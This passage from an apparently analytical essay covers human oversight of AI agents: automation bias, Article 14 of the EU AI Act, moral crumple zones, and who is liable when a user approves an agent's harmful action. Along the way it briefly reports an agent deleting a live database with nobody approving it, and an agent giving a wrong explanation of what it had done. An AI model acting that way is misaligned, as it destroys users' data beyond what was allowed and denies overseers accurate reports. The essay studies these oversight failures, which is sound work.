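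Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight to some extent.

Much of Green's evidence comes from algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge may have no better way to predict this, but an agent's user usually knows what they asked for. This makes Green's argument that people can't oversee machines somewhat weaker for agents. The argument about legitimacy still seems just as strong, because a company can release an agent that makes serious mistakes and point to the approval button as the safeguard.

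### Designing and testing oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that oversight can work if organisations design it well. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and practical means to act. The shop's owner had the authority to refuse the deletion and a button for doing so, but the prompt left out who the customers were, so on this view the design had failed before the owner clicked.

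Gaube and colleagues also recommend overseeing many tasks together, not just single outputs. A shop owner might see one bad deletion, but a provider with records from thousands of users could notice that its agent often misreads the word "inactive".

This only partly answers Green. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several AI agents interact, and that bad design can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found that even having two official overseers created a risk that neither would feel fully responsible.

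A regulator would also need to find out whether a particular arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the overseer would use the button when needed. Anthropic's testers had a button to refuse each command, and most of them still approved a dangerous one.

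The alternative is an experiment that measures how many errors overseers catch. This takes time and expertise, and it may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. A small test also gives only a rough estimate. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. For some problems, such as unfair hiring decisions, people may not agree on which outputs are errors. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where its answers aren't clear enough.

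*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the clause on automation bias into more specific questions that auditors can ask, including which design choices reduce the bias and whether more than one person oversees each case.

### Whether awareness is enough

Article 14's only requirement about automation bias is that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The experiments on training suggest that awareness prevents some errors but leaves many. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper argues that Article 14 anticipates this kind of failure but can't prevent it. The figure shows how serious the bias can be, but not how much a warning would reduce it.

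Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. They argue that a notice wouldn't be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and that providers should therefore have to take measures that reduce the bias.

Such a duty would be hard to enforce. A court usually examines one decision, and a person might approve one bad action because of automation bias, lack of knowledge or bad luck. A pattern of approvals is better evidence. If the records show 300 approvals at two seconds each, an expert witness could reasonably conclude that nobody was reading the prompts.

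To avoid fines, providers might also add so many warnings that overseers start rejecting good outputs, which would harm deployers and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that technical standards refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including the tendency to distrust algorithms too much.

### Blaming the nearest human

When oversight fails, people often blame the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

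One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency cooling pumps, and the press soon blamed human error. But the operators believed there was too much water because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that morning.

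In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic brakes. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

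Green describes a similar response after police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators in these cases did nothing wrong, and the argument is about public blame, not legal liability. The examples can't show how common the pattern is. Newspapers blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Headlines about the deleted PocketOS database also blamed the agent, although in that case nobody had approved the deletion.

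Regulators can examine a system's design as well as its user's conduct. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the US road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which requires drivers to keep paying attention. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update.

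The same reasoning could apply to permission prompts. Anthropic believes that many users approve them without reading them, so it could hardly claim that careless approval was unforeseeable.

### The user who clicked "approve"

There seems to be no leading court case yet about a user who approved an agent's harmful action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that people who supervise agents may face liability claims, even though agents can make hundreds of decisions, too many to realistically review one by one.

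The provider's liability may depend on who suffers the loss. If the shop's owner loses customer records, the provider's terms of service may limit what the owner can claim. But if the agent's mistake harms a supplier who never agreed to those terms, those terms generally can't take away the supplier's right to sue.

A claim against the user would often turn on negligence. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

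cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Hand's test resembles the earlier rule for when a prompt is worth reading, except that the harm includes other people's losses. Suppose a mistake would mean 30 hours of lost work. That is above the earlier threshold of seven hours for everyone's losses combined, so an employee who skims the prompt fails the test. Skimming is still in the employee's own interest, because the threshold is 70 hours for someone who bears a tenth of the loss. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and the employer often has to pay for damage that an employee causes at work.

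A log can prove that the owner clicked to approve an action, but not that the owner could have recognised the mistake from the prompt. Someone who approved a command to wipe a live database has a weaker excuse than someone whose prompt mentioned only "inactive" customers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter for systems under the AI Act.

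Regulators' guidance on human approval mostly concerns decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Green quotes the UK's data protection regulator as warning that a decision can still count as automated after a human has "rubber-stamped" it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's top court similarly held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, even when an employee formally makes that choice. A manager's two-second approval of an agent's loan refusal may therefore not satisfy the GDPR. Deleting a shop's customer records would be unlikely to have serious enough effects for Article 22 to apply.

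Some writers want to move more liability to companies. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports an argument that the law could treat hard-to-oversee AI systems as defective products. The EU proposed separate AI liability rules but withdrew them, according to a report cited in *Humanwashing* (2026).

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and would place responsibility on the people who configure the agent. It also recommends relying on records made automatically at the time instead of the agent's explanation, which can be wrong, as it was in the SaaStr case. But users also configure agents when they choose permission settings and write rules about what the agent may do without asking. Unless the law distinguishes between a provider's choices and a customer's, the owner of a small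 shop could bear most of the liability.
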